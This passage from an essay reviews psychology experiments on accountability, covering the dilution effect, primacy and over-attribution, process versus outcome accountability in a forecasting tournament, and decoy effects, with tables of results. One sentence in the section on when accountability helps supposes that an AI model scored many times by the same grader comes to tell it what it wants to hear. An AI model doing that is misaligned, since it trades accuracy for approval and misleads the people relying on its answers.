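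The instructions warned all of the students that the information might not be useful, and said that anyone who found it useless should predict a GPA of 3.0, roughly the average at Berkeley, or tick 6, the midpoint of the scale for David. The table shows how far the average prediction was from those two values. It combines the versions that pointed to higher and lower predictions, because their results were almost mirror images, so each figure is based on 20 students.

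| What the students read | Robert's GPA, not accountable | Robert's GPA, accountable | David, not accountable | David, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With more relevant facts that agreed | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| With relevant facts that disagreed | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

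Irrelevant facts moved both groups' predictions toward the average, but they moved the accountable students' predictions about twice as far. Among students who expected no interview, the gap between high and low predictions shrank by 45 percent for Robert and 38 percent for David. Among accountable students, it shrank by 82 percent in both cases. Accountable students who knew only Robert's study hours predicted a GPA of roughly 3.6 for the hard worker and 2.4 for the idler, who studied a tenth as much. When they also knew about his tennis and his cheerfulness, they predicted about 3.1 and 2.9.

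The difference between accountable and unaccountable students was narrowly statistically significant for both Robert and David. The same 160 people judged both men, so the second result isn't a fully independent confirmation of the first.

### Caution or over-use of evidence

A student who expects to explain her prediction to an interviewer might decide that predicting an average result is safest. If so, the taped interview changed what the students were willing to say, perhaps without changing their view of Robert. Tetlock and Boettger designed the other conditions to test this.

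General caution should affect every prediction. Accountable students should have stayed closer to the average even when they read only relevant facts, but their predictions were slightly further from it, 0.62 against 0.575 for Robert and 2.55 against 2.35 for David. They should also have held back when several facts pointed to the same extreme conclusion. Instead they went further than the unaccountable students, most clearly with David, where the distance was 3.65 against 2.65. The interview made students more moderate only when they had something to be moderate about, or thought they had. (Accountable students did report slightly less confidence in their predictions overall, so the interview may have made them a bit more careful in that sense.)

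Accountability does not seem to have made the students better at telling which facts matter. If it had, the accountable students should have been less affected by tennis and jokes than the others, and more affected by real counter-evidence. But they reacted only slightly more strongly to real counter-evidence about Robert than to trivia. Their predictions about him were 0.11 from the average after irrelevant facts and 0.075 after contradictory ones. With David, unaccountable students distinguished sharply between irrelevant facts (1.45) and contradictory ones (0.15), while accountable students hardly did (0.45 and 0.25).

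Accountability led the students to use more of what they had read, whether or not it was relevant. This explains why their predictions became more extreme in one condition and less extreme in another. It also fits what they wrote about Robert and David before predicting. One student took the fact that Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months as a sign of "emotional instability", and so of poor grades. Another decided a cheerful person must be superficial. A third thought playing sport showed a high energy level, which would help academically.

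### How much complicated thinking explains

Two coders scored these written impressions from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures whether a person sees more than one side to something and connects the sides. "This person does nothing but study" would score low, and an account of how Robert's talent and enjoyment of his work combine to produce good results would score higher. When the students read irrelevant facts, the accountable ones averaged 2.10 for both Robert and David, against 1.50 and 1.60 for the others. When they read only Robert's study hours, the interview made no difference, perhaps because they had so little to think about.

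If accountable people dilute more because they think in more complex ways, the difference should disappear when students' impressions are equally complex. Holding complexity constant removed only part of it. Among the 40 students who read irrelevant facts about Robert, the correlation between being accountable and making an extreme prediction shrank from −0.36 to −0.21. For David it shrank from −0.35 to −0.23. The remaining correlations aren't statistically significant, but 40 people are too few to conclude that the difference is gone, and Tetlock and Boettger call the correlations "fairly substantial". In a further analysis that adjusted for complexity, the extra dilution among accountable students was still significant for Robert and fell just short of significance for David ($p = 0.08$). Tetlock and Boettger describe the support for their explanation as moderate at most.

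The complexity measure is also a problem, because a student gets a score of 2 for using qualifiers or admitting uncertainty, and the accountable students scored about 2. Somebody who felt unsure about Robert would probably write a hedged description and make a hedged prediction, without the description causing the prediction. One result makes this explanation less likely. When the extra facts were relevant and agreed with each other, students who wrote more complex impressions tended to make more extreme predictions. That tendency wasn't significant by itself ($r = 0.25$ for Robert and $0.23$ for David), but it differed clearly from the correlation of $-0.46$ that Tetlock and Boettger found for both men when the extra facts were irrelevant.

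Complexity also explains little about the ordinary dilution effect. Among students who expected no interview, complexity had no significant relation to how extreme their predictions were, and adjusting for it changed none of the results. These students still diluted their predictions, possibly because of the similarity or averaging described above. An audience therefore seems to add a second cause of dilution.

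### Why would they tell me that?

Tetlock and Boettger raise a serious objection to calling any of this a bias. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that people in conversation normally assume what others tell them is relevant. If a friend asks how you think Robert is doing at college and mentions that he has never dated anyone for more than two months, you would reasonably wonder why she brought it up. Students given a list of facts by a psychologist can make the same assumption. They may be wrong about the experimenter's intentions without being bad at weighing evidence.

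The objection applies especially to the accountable students, who expected to talk with the researchers about the types of information people use. They might well have concluded that the researchers wanted them to use the information provided. The instructions warned everyone that it might not be useful, but students may still have taken the effort of writing it all down as a sign that it mattered.

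Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger (1996) tested the objection by varying whether people had reason to assume the facts were relevant and whether they were accountable. Accountable people diluted their predictions when they had reason to assume the facts were relevant, but not when the instructions told them not to assume this. So some of what looked like poor weighing of evidence in 1989 was probably an attempt to cooperate with the experimenter. The result also means that accountable people can ignore irrelevant facts if they are told they may.

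Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, reached a similar conclusion from judgements about a product. Irrelevant information diluted people's opinions as usual, but not when the researchers had warned them that some of it might be irrelevant. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found at best weak support for the conversational explanation. Neither his new experiment with 224 people nor his combined analysis of earlier studies supported it. In *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), Igou defended the original conclusion, and Kemmelmeier then rejected his objections.

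I think Kemmelmeier's better argument comes from outside the laboratory. Accountants checking a company's books also underreact to good evidence when it is mixed with useless evidence, although nobody chose the useless evidence for them to read and the company may be trying to mislead them.

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to remove the experimenter as the apparent source of the facts by attributing them to witnesses. They gave 185 people a summary of a real court case in Paris, in which Siem was accused of an assault that led to a man's death, and asked how likely it was that he had done it. Some people then read a reliable witness's evidence that Siem had threatened the victim, and their average estimate rose by 7 points out of 100. Others read that evidence along with an unreliable witness's remarks that Siem took long strides and wore bright clothes, and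 their average estimate fell by 1 point. When the same statements came without a named source, the average estimate rose by 9 points for the threat alone and by 5 points for the threat and the remarks together.

Dilution was statistically significant across the experiment, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Without witnesses, the two groups finished almost level, at 69.9 and 69.2, and differed mostly in where they started. Using witnesses also doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone still chose to include Siem's clothes in a short summary of the case.

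*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Kemmelmeier, 2004) reports three experiments with 259 people on whether sorting the evidence reduces dilution. Telling people to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones didn't reduce it, but having them remove the irrelevant ones did. If people can identify a fact as irrelevant and still let it affect their prediction, dilution can't come only from mistaking irrelevant facts for relevant ones.

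The assumption probably does affect which facts people read too much into. Tetlock and Boettger expected dilution to disappear if nobody could connect the extra facts, such as methane storms on Jupiter, to Robert's grades. Fein and Hilton (1992) reported a consistent result in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members*. Irrelevant details about a political candidate weakened the link between people's attitude to the candidate's party and their intention to vote for the candidate, especially when the details were of a kind that is usually informative.

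### Using more evidence without weighing it better

Simonson's students gave more weight to the hard-to-dispute argument that one beer was plainly better than another. Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students had an equally safe answer available, because the instructions offered the average as a reasonable guess. They moved away from the average when the evidence was strong, and they reached it after reading trivia only because they had tried to make sense of the trivia. Their mistake was in how they weighed the evidence, and it can be explained without assuming that they preferred a defensible answer to a better one.

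The two mechanisms may still overlap. If an interviewer asks "What did you make of his dating history?", a theory about emotional instability is easier to defend than "I ignored it". A student who expects that question might use the fact for that reason, which would be justifiability bias about a consideration instead of an option. Simonson asked his students whether they expected criticism over middle options, but Tetlock and Boettger didn't ask theirs whether they expected criticism for ignoring a fact. The 1989 results therefore can't distinguish this bias from a sincere but misguided effort to be thorough.

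The remedy depends on why people use irrelevant facts. If they expect their audience to ask about those facts, the audience can say in advance that it will accept "I ignored it" as an answer. If they can't help being influenced by what they have read, that promise will have little effect, and someone has to remove the irrelevant facts before they make the judgement. The 1996 experiment favours the first remedy and Kemmelmeier's experiments favour the second. It's unclear how far the extra dilution extends beyond students. Earlier studies of auditors had found that accountability made no difference to dilution, but *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) reports that it did among internal auditors.

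## The case that accountability improves judgement

Tetlock spent several years showing that taped interviews could improve people's judgement before he showed that a similar interview could make dilution worse. The argument for accountability starts from the idea that many errors happen because people settle on a plausible impression too soon and nothing prompts them to check it.

Suppose a manager likes a job applicant within the first five minutes of an interview. If nobody will ask about her decision, she may read the rest of his file as confirmation. If she knows from the start that she must explain the decision to a colleague whose tastes she can't guess, she has to work out what the colleague might object to. The colleague might mention the lukewarm references, or ask whether charm matters for this job. Those are also the reasons she might be wrong, so she checks her own judgement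 by preparing for the conversation. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger expect people to criticise their own thinking in advance like this when they don't know what their audience thinks. On this view, having to justify a choice mostly helps, because the judgement that is easiest to defend against an unpredictable critic is usually correct.

The argument depends on timing. If the manager hears about her colleague only after she has decided, her first impression has already shaped how she read the file, and she will probably reread it to find reasons she was right.

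### Three experiments on hasty judgements

In 1983 Tetlock asked people to read the evidence in a criminal case and judge the defendant's guilt. Everyone read the same evidence, but some read the evidence against the defendant first and others read the evidence in the defendant's favour first. The order shouldn't have mattered, but people who didn't expect to justify their judgement gave more weight to whatever they read first, which psychologists call a primacy effect. The effect disappeared among people who learned before reading that they would have to justify their judgement, and those people also remembered more of the evidence. People who learned this only after reading were as swayed by the order as those who didn't expect to justify their judgement.

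Warning people that they would be held accountable worked better before they saw the evidence than after. The early warning probably changed how they took in the evidence, because a late warning should have worked as well if accountability only made people more careful about what they said. Tetlock and colleagues describe the change as a greater willingness to pay attention to all the evidence and revise a first impression when something contradicted it.

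Tetlock used the same three groups in 1985 to study over-attribution, the habit of explaining what people do by their character or opinions when their situation is enough to explain it. Participants read an essay for or against affirmative action and judged what its writer really thought. Some heard that the writer had chosen the side, and others that it had been assigned. People who expected no questions inferred that the writer believed the essay even when the side was assigned, which made it weak evidence of the writer's opinions. People who knew in advance that they would have to justify their impression made more allowance for the assignment. The late warning again made no difference.

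In a 1987 study of overconfidence by Tetlock and Kim, people read how real test takers had answered some questions on a personality test, predicted their other answers, and rated their confidence in each prediction. Those who learned beforehand that they would have to explain themselves made more accurate predictions, and their confidence was closer to their actual success rate. They also wrote more complex descriptions of the test takers, and Tetlock and Kim's analysis suggested that this more complex thinking produced both improvements.

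The 1987 experiment is the best evidence of the three that accountability makes people more accurate, because the test takers' real answers showed who was right. The experiment also makes it less likely that accountable people improve simply by trying harder. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, making a judgement more important tends to increase overconfidence, while accountability reduced it.

A later experiment supports only half of the result. Ruscio (2000) had 112 people make clinical predictions of the sort a psychologist makes about a patient. In some versions of the task, accountability made their confidence match their performance more closely, but it was unrelated to their accuracy. So people who expect to explain themselves may get better at knowing how much they know without getting better at the judgement. That would still be useful, because a doctor who realises she is unsure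 can order another test.

People usually overrate their own abilities and qualities, but they do so less when they expect to explain their ratings to someone. *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?* attributes this to people thinking more about their weaknesses when they expect to be evaluated. Tetlock and Mellers also describe experiments in which accountable people took evidence against their own hypotheses more seriously and judged more accurately how two things vary together.

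People in the primacy and over-attribution experiments made errors because they used too little of the information they had, while the students who read about Robert's tennis used too much.

### Three ways to prepare for a conversation

By 1989 the evidence on accountability looked contradictory. Accountability seemed to make some people think harder, some agree with their audience, and some defend the views they already held. Tetlock and colleagues thought the same people could respond in all three ways, depending on the circumstances, and tested this with 325 students.

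The students gave their opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some expected nobody to know what they had said. Others expected to justify their opinions to another student in a taped discussion. Some of this second group learned nothing about the other student, some learned that the other student's views were consistently liberal, and some learned that they were consistently conservative.

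The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Half of the students spent five minutes writing down their thoughts on each issue and then marked their position on a set of scales, while the other half marked their position first. Everyone who was going to have a discussion knew about it before starting either task.

The table shows the averages. Coders scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity from 1 to 7, as in the dilution experiment. Positions also run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers are more liberal.

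| Whom the student expected to answer to | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| A student with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal student | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative student | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Students who faced an unknown partner and could think first wrote the most complex thoughts of any group. Their positions barely moved, so they don't seem to have taken the easy option of moving to the midpoint of the scale (4).

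Students who knew their partner's views and could think before marking a position moved toward those views, in either direction. Students who had already marked a position did not. They wrote simpler thoughts than students who answered to nobody, and more of those thoughts supported the position they had taken. Commitment alone didn't cause this, since students who expected no discussion wrote about equally complex thoughts in either order. An audience whose views were unknown made thinking more complex when students thought before committing (2.05 against 1.56 with no audience) and less complex when they committed first (1.39 against 1.64).

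Tetlock and colleagues had assumed that people conform to a known audience because it saves effort. If so, students who marked their position straight away should have conformed at least as much as the others, but they hardly conformed at all. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the students who did conform had first tried to see the issue as their partner would, and had adopted some of that view.

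The students' notes fit this explanation. The instructions described the notes as confidential and untraceable, yet students who expected a liberal partner wrote more liberal thoughts than students who expected no partner (2.00 per issue against 1.75) and fewer conservative ones (0.49 against 0.78). When the researchers adjusted for these thoughts, the shift in positions shrank but didn't disappear, so some of it was probably for show. This weakens the hope that honest reflection will protect people from pleasing their audience, because these students seem to have come to agree with theirs through reflection.

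The results are modest evidence that accountability improves judgement. Capital punishment has no agreed right answer, so the experiment could measure only how people thought. Even the most self-critical group wasn't very self-critical, with an average score of 2.05. A student scored 1 for only calling capital punishment barbaric, and 3 for seeing two sides, for example that some crimes seem to demand it but courts sometimes convict innocent people.

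### When accountability should help

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, take an interest in how people reached their judgement, be reasonably well informed and have a legitimate reason to ask.

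The experiments on first impressions and over-attribution directly support the condition about timing, because the late warnings had no effect. The 1989 experiment suggests that an early warning isn't enough if people must take a position before they have time to think.

The audience's views need to be unknown because people who know them can prepare by agreeing. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which account, research and creative staff at several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Most employees know roughly what their superiors want, and an AI model is in effect in the same position after many rounds of scoring by the same grader. An unknown audience is therefore much easier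 to arrange in a laboratory than elsewhere.

The audience's interest in accuracy matters because people prepare for the objections they expect. Chang and colleagues give the example of forecasters who would work on their jokes because their audience rewards funny explanations. Similarly, a consultant whose client wants confident advice might prepare to sound certain.

The audience also has to know enough to object to a bad argument. A doctor explaining a diagnosis to another doctor has to consider the alternatives the other will think of, but may only need a clear story for someone who knows no medicine. Tetlock has some evidence for this from work on over-attribution. When people expected only to pass on their views to someone who knew nothing about the subject, they over-attributed more than usual. But they expected to inform their listener, not to defend themselves, so the listener's ignorance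 may not be the reason.

People may resent an illegitimate demand for an explanation instead of thinking about the question. Patil and colleagues note that a word or two can turn a polite request for an explanation into an order, and that "help us to understand why you see things as you do" suggests more respect than an instruction to defend one's views. They think such signals could strongly affect how people respond, but say that researchers haven't fully investigated this. Legitimacy is a plausible condition, but it has less direct support than timing.

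When an audience asks about their process, people have to answer for something they can control. They can look for evidence against a forecast, even though they can't guarantee that it will come true. The rest of this section covers the experiments on this condition, whose results conflict more than those for the other conditions.

The conditions rarely all hold at once. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that "only quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" made people more self-critical and more resistant to bias. His defence of accountability therefore covers only a few arrangements, most of which psychologists designed.

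Even under ideal conditions, Lerner and Tetlock found, accountability doesn't cure biases that come from not knowing a formal rule. It can make people attend to information they already know how to use, but it can't teach them statistics. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test detects 9 of them but also gives a false alarm for 89 of the 990 healthy people. A patient tests positive. The chance that she has the disease is

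$$\frac{9}{9 + 89} \approx 9\%$$

Someone who doesn't know to compare the true alarms with all the alarms may answer 90 percent, because the test catches nine cases in ten. He can spend an hour imagining a critic's objections and still give the same answer, since he doesn't know the objection that would help him, though his explanation may become more fluent.

### Answering for the method or for the result

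In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared process and outcome accountability in tasks where people estimated probabilities about other people's attitudes. According to Patil and colleagues, process accountability produced better-calibrated estimates. Estimates are well calibrated when, for example, about 70 percent of the things a person calls 70 percent likely turn out to be true.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates offered two explanations. The first is that people who answer for results may become too anxious to think flexibly, while people who answer for their method know they will be safe if they follow a defensible one. The second is that a demand for accuracy includes no guidance on how to be accurate. They compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player.

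Patil and colleagues doubt that the groups in such experiments differ only in the type of accountability. In the study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, and in many others, researchers told the process group that someone would interview them about how they had reached their judgements, while the outcome group got only a cash bonus for good results. An interview may make people feel that the researchers value their contribution, which could improve their work whatever the questions were about. The outcome group also often knew the standard it had to meet, while the process group had to guess what a good procedure was. The advantage of process accountability may therefore come partly from not knowing what the audience wants.

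The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several pieces of information. Process accountability gave better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each piece of information counts separately. It lost this advantage in tasks where the pieces have to be read together, as when two drugs are safe alone but dangerous in combination. This is because process accountability helps people work out what each piece of information contributes, which isn't enough when the pieces interact. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no benefit.

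All of these were short laboratory tasks with answers the researchers already knew. People had little chance to learn from their results, and such learning is the main way outcome accountability might help.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Chang and colleagues tested process and outcome accountability over a much longer period, in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers forecast political and economic events. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015, and change their forecasts until each question closed. The volunteers weren't typical of the public, since 94 percent had completed four years of higher education.

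Everyone took a 90-minute forecasting course that covered habits such as checking how often similar events had happened before and reviewing past mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned people to be accountable for their accuracy, their process or both equally.

The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, such as updating forecasts often, following links to news stories and citing sources. The other half was based on ratings from other trained forecasters, who judged how useful each written justification was and how well it applied the course. Each justification received about 11 ratings on average. An unlikely event could not lower anyone's process score.

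To measure accuracy, the researchers used the Brier score. If a forecaster gives probability $p_k$ to outcome $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 if that outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$B = \sum_k (p_k - o_k)^2$$

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Someone who gives a 75 percent chance to an event that then happens, and 25 percent to its not happening, scores $0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.125$. The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored the average.

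| Group | Brier score of the average forecast |
|---|---|
| **Main experiment** | |
| Outcome accountability | 0.277 |
| Both kinds, equally weighted | 0.297 |
| Process accountability | 0.330 |
| Outcome accountability, no training | 0.269 |
| **Separate comparison** | |
| Outcome accountability | 0.282 |
| No accountability | 0.411 |

On a question with two possible answers, a forecaster would score 0.277 by giving about 63 percent to the right one, 0.330 by giving it about 59 percent and 0.411 by giving it about 55 percent. Someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.5. The outcome group's lead over the process group is about a quarter of a standard deviation and is statistically clear. But the difference between individual forecasters was barely significant on the Brier score and not significant on a second measure of accuracy.

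Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to help at first, because good guidelines protect beginners from common mistakes, and outcome accountability to work better later. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on questions that appeared early in the season, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. The researchers' explanation is that people who answered for accuracy felt free to try different methods and keep whatever worked, while people who answered for their process stayed closer to the guidelines.

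Feedback may explain some of the gap. The outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month, whenever a question closed. The process group learned how events had turned out but didn't get a breakdown of its accuracy until the season ended. More of its members also dropped out, 22 percent against 14 percent among people who worked alone. A process group with regular accuracy scores might have kept up. The group that was accountable for both process and outcome, and received both scores, did nearly as well as the outcome group.

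The much larger gap between outcome accountability and no accountability, 0.282 against 0.411, would be the best support for accountability, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. They recruited the forecasters without accountability through press coverage, with fewer entry requirements, had them forecast on a separate platform, and gave them no training or feedback on their forecasts. Training probably doesn't account for the gap, because untrained forecasters in the main experiment did as well as trained ones. The lack of feedback might, since it's hard to improve without hearing how you are doing.

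The tournament also suited outcome accountability. Every question had a definite answer within months, and the researchers adjusted for difficulty, so nobody could gain by answering only easy questions. Tetlock and Mellers describe how much harder it is to score predictions in government. If analysts warn of a disaster and officials prevent it, the warning looks wrong. If they predict that a disaster will happen within ten years, nobody can score them until the ten years are up.

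The process scores rewarded use of the course's guidelines, and in every group, forecasters who reported using them more often were more accurate. Yet the people with the strongest incentive to use them did worse than the rest. Deliberate padding probably isn't the reason, because the researchers didn't tell forecasters exactly which behaviour they were counting. Chang and colleagues think that events contained lessons that the guidelines, drawn from earlier years, had missed. Another possibility is that the guidelines help less when people adopt them because someone is checking than when people adopt them because they work.

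The researchers also recorded how other forecasters responded to the written justifications. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6 percent of the justifications they saw from the process group, which answered for its reasoning, 9.9 percent of those from the group that answered for both reasoning and accuracy, and 8.2 percent of those from the outcome group, which answered only for accuracy. These changes improved accuracy 85 percent of the time, and by about the same amount whichever group had written the justification. The process group's justifications were therefore the most persuasive, though its own forecasts were less accurate than the outcome group's.

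## Whether accountability itself makes the biases worse

People who answer to nobody still fall for decoys and dilute their predictions, so accountability can't be the only cause of either bias. It's less clear what an audience adds. If an audience makes people look for arguments, decoys should have more influence on those who expect to explain themselves. If it only makes people think harder, it should reduce hasty errors but not errors that people don't recognise. The decoy effect may be an unrecognised error, because few shoppers know that a plainly worse third option shouldn't affect their choice between the other two.

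Simonson found that students were more swayed by decoys when they expected their class to judge their choices, but they were no more drawn to middle options. Later experiments on hiring and job choice had less consistent results.

### Hiring someone and having to explain it

Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006), in *Context effects on group-based employee selection decisions*, asked people to play a manager hiring a salesperson, either alone or in a group. The researchers said that the case was real and that they knew how each candidate had later performed. They also varied whether people would have to answer for their decision process or for the outcome. A decoy effect appeared overall, but it held only when people, whether alone or in groups, knew they would have to justify their decision process.

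The audience in Simonson's study strengthened an existing effect, while the audience in this one seems to have produced the effect. The harm came from process accountability, which complicates the case for accountability because the same kind improved the calibration of estimates in the experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates. One possible reason for the harm is that people who must explain their method need something to say, and "she beat the other candidate on everything" sounds like a method. People who answer only for the salesperson's performance don't need that explanation.

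The group result is also surprising, because Mercier and Sperber think people are good at spotting other people's weak arguments. A group might have noticed that beating a poor candidate proves very little, but discussion evidently didn't prevent the effect.

An effect can easily be statistically significant in one condition but not in another even when the true difference between the conditions is small. The claim that decoys work *only* on people who must explain themselves therefore has less support than the claim that they work on those people, and a later experiment contradicts the first claim.

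### Accountability and regret

In *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013) suspected that justifying a choice to yourself differs from justifying it to someone else. In their first experiment, 62 business students imagined choosing between three jobs. One job scored 83 out of 100 for interest and 34 out of 50 for promotion prospects, and another scored 74 and 43. The third was a decoy, slightly worse than one of these jobs on one score and equal to it on the other.

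Every student saw two jobs and a decoy, which favoured one job for some students and the other job for the rest. If decoys had no influence, about half should have chosen the job their decoy favoured, but 20 out of 23 (87 percent) did. Another 39 students first read a warning that they might end up in a job they didn't like, regret their decision and wish they had picked another. Only 24 of them (62 percent) chose the favoured job.

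The second experiment added an accountable group. Students in this group read that they would write a short essay explaining their decision process, that a graduate student would evaluate it, and that the researchers would interview some of them. Half of the experiment's 242 students chose a job for themselves, and half recommended a plant manager to a client company. The table shows the share who chose the option the decoy favoured.

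| Task | Control | Accountable to others | Warned about regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a job | 71% | 70% | 45% |
| Recommending a candidate | 66% | 83% | 38% |
| Both tasks | 68% | 76% | 41% |

The warning about regret removed the decoy effect in both tasks. Accountability didn't remove it, but we can't tell from this experiment whether accountability made it worse. The rise from 68 to 76 percent isn't statistically significant, and with about 80 students in each group, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 22. The rise among students recommending a candidate was larger but also not significant ($p = 0.13$), and Connolly and colleagues call it at best a weak replication of Slaughter, Bagger and Li's result. In that experiment, people who didn't have to explain their process weren't swayed by the decoy, whereas the control students here clearly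 were.

The experiment may have understated the effect of accountability. Both tasks used the same scores, and most students preferred the option that scored 5 out of 9 and 80 out of 100 to the one that scored 7 and 66. When the decoy favoured this more popular option, 35 of 40 control students and all 40 accountable students chose it, so the accountable group could not have shown a larger effect.

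Only 49 percent of the accountable students said afterwards that they had expected to explain their choice. Of those 39 students, 37 (95 percent) chose the favoured option, significantly more than in the control group. The other 41 accountable students chose it only 59 percent of the time, less often than the control students. Accountability may have worsened the bias in the students who took it seriously, but perhaps the students who read the instructions carefully were also the ones who noticed that one option beat another. Connolly and colleagues sensibly base their conclusions on the whole group.

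The weak instructions also matter outside the laboratory. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, treat accountability as a state of mind, because people respond to the scrutiny they expect and may not expect the scrutiny that formally exists. When an employer announces a review, some employees may not think it applies to them, as apparently happened with half of Connolly's students.

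### Justifying a choice to yourself

Connolly and colleagues think people hold an argument to a lower standard when it is meant for others. A student who expects a graduate student to read her essay looks for a presentable argument, and "I picked a winner" is good enough because the option she chose does beat the decoy. A student who imagines regretting her choice asks whether she would find any consolation in that argument if she ended up in a bad job, and sees that she wouldn't.

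The students' own reports fit this explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, accountable students rated their concern with justifying the choice to others at 3.68, against 2.96 for the control group. Students warned about regret were the most concerned with justifying it to themselves, at 4.42 against 3.48. Students who cared more about convincing others were more likely to choose the favoured option, and those who cared more about convincing themselves were less likely to.

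After choosing, all the students described how they had decided. Among accountable students, 38 percent pointed out that the decoy was worse than the option it favoured, compared with 15 percent of control students and 14 percent of those warned about regret. Of the 53 students who pointed this out, 52 had chosen the favoured option. Among the other 189 students, 52 percent had chosen it.

These figures could mean that noticing the decoy's inferiority persuaded students to choose the option that beat it. But the students wrote their accounts after choosing, so the inferiority may just have been convenient to mention. Only students who had chosen the option that beat the decoy had a reason to bring it up, so we would expect nearly everyone who did to have chosen that option, even if the inferiority had influenced nobody.

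Accountable students also wrote much more, typically about 42 words against 12 in the control group, so they had more room to mention anything. Sixty percent of them gave the reasonable argument that they had chosen the option that was better on the dimension they cared about more, compared with 38 percent of control students. Similarly, accountable students in the dilution experiment used both good and bad evidence more freely.

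Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that the accounts may be after-the-fact rationalisation. They asked for the accounts at the end because asking earlier might have changed the choices. The ratings of concern have the same problem, since students also gave those after choosing.

The warning about regret may also have pushed students away from whichever option they first leaned toward, by telling them they might wish they had picked something else. If most of them leaned toward the option that beat the decoy, the warning would reduce that option's share without making anyone more critical of the argument for it. The option's 41 percent share is a little below the 50 percent we would expect if students ignored the decoy, but the gap could be chance.

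Thinking about regret doesn't always make easily defended options less attractive. Connolly and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Simonson in which people who thought about later regret were more likely to choose a well-known, expensive brand over a cheaper unknown one. The brand's reputation gave them a justification they could accept themselves. So when people justify a choice to themselves, they seem to reject the argument a decoy provides but accept some other defensible reasons, and it's hard to predict which ones.

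### Giving reasons without being judged

People who must explain a choice usually expect to give reasons and to have those reasons judged. Simonson and Nowlis (2000) studied the two separately in *The role of explanations and need for uniqueness in consumer decision making*. They propose that explaining a decision turns attention from choosing an option to choosing a reason. People who like to be different then tend to choose unusual reasons, and so make unusual choices. Simonson and Nowlis found this pattern in decisions about switching to a brand on sale, taking the compromise option and accepting a gamble with a possible loss.

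Expecting others to evaluate the choice worked against the effect of giving reasons rather than causing it. Learning what other people preferred, or hearing that one's earlier decisions had been poor, also worked against it. All three encourage people to conform. A shopper who enjoys being different might give a curious stranger an odd reason for an odd choice, but make a more conventional choice if she expects the stranger to judge it.

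This may explain some of the disagreement between the decoy experiments. Simonson's students in 1989 expected to be evaluated but knew only that they might be asked for reasons. Connolly's students knew that they would also have to write an essay, so they had a strong incentive to think of reasons as well as an incentive to play safe. Connolly and colleagues suggest that these two incentives may have partly cancelled out. They didn't test this, nor did they measure how much a person likes to be different, which Simonson and Nowlis's finding depends on.

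### Whether decoys work outside a table of numbers

Simonson's beers and Connolly's jobs were described with numbers, which is rarely how shoppers see products. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) doubt that the decoy effect survives without numerical descriptions. In 19 of their 38 studies, people chose between things they could see, taste or picture, such as fruit, drinks, hotel rooms and films. None of the 19 produced a significant decoy effect. When the researchers offered cherry and grape Kool-Aid, 53 percent chose grape. When they added a half-strength grape Kool-Aid, the share choosing regular grape fell to 39 percent.

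They then kept the options the same and changed only how people learned about them. In some studies, people chose between gambles and either read the chance of winning as a percentage or saw it as the shaded part of a wheel. In another, people chose between televisions and saw either a quality rating or a sharper or blurrier picture. The table shows the share who chose the option the decoy favoured, before and after the researchers added it.

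| Option favoured by the decoy | Described in numbers | Shown in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of winning $516 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| 28% chance of winning $33 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Medium-quality television, $350 | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

The decoy had a large effect when people read numbers, but no effect in the two gambles when they saw a wheel. The television's fall from 53 to 35 percent was probably chance. Frederick and colleagues repeated the study with 4,033 people browsing the web. The decoy had no effect when the options were shown as pictures, and it helped the favoured television when they were shown as numbers, though only after the researchers corrected for people who seemed to be clicking at random.

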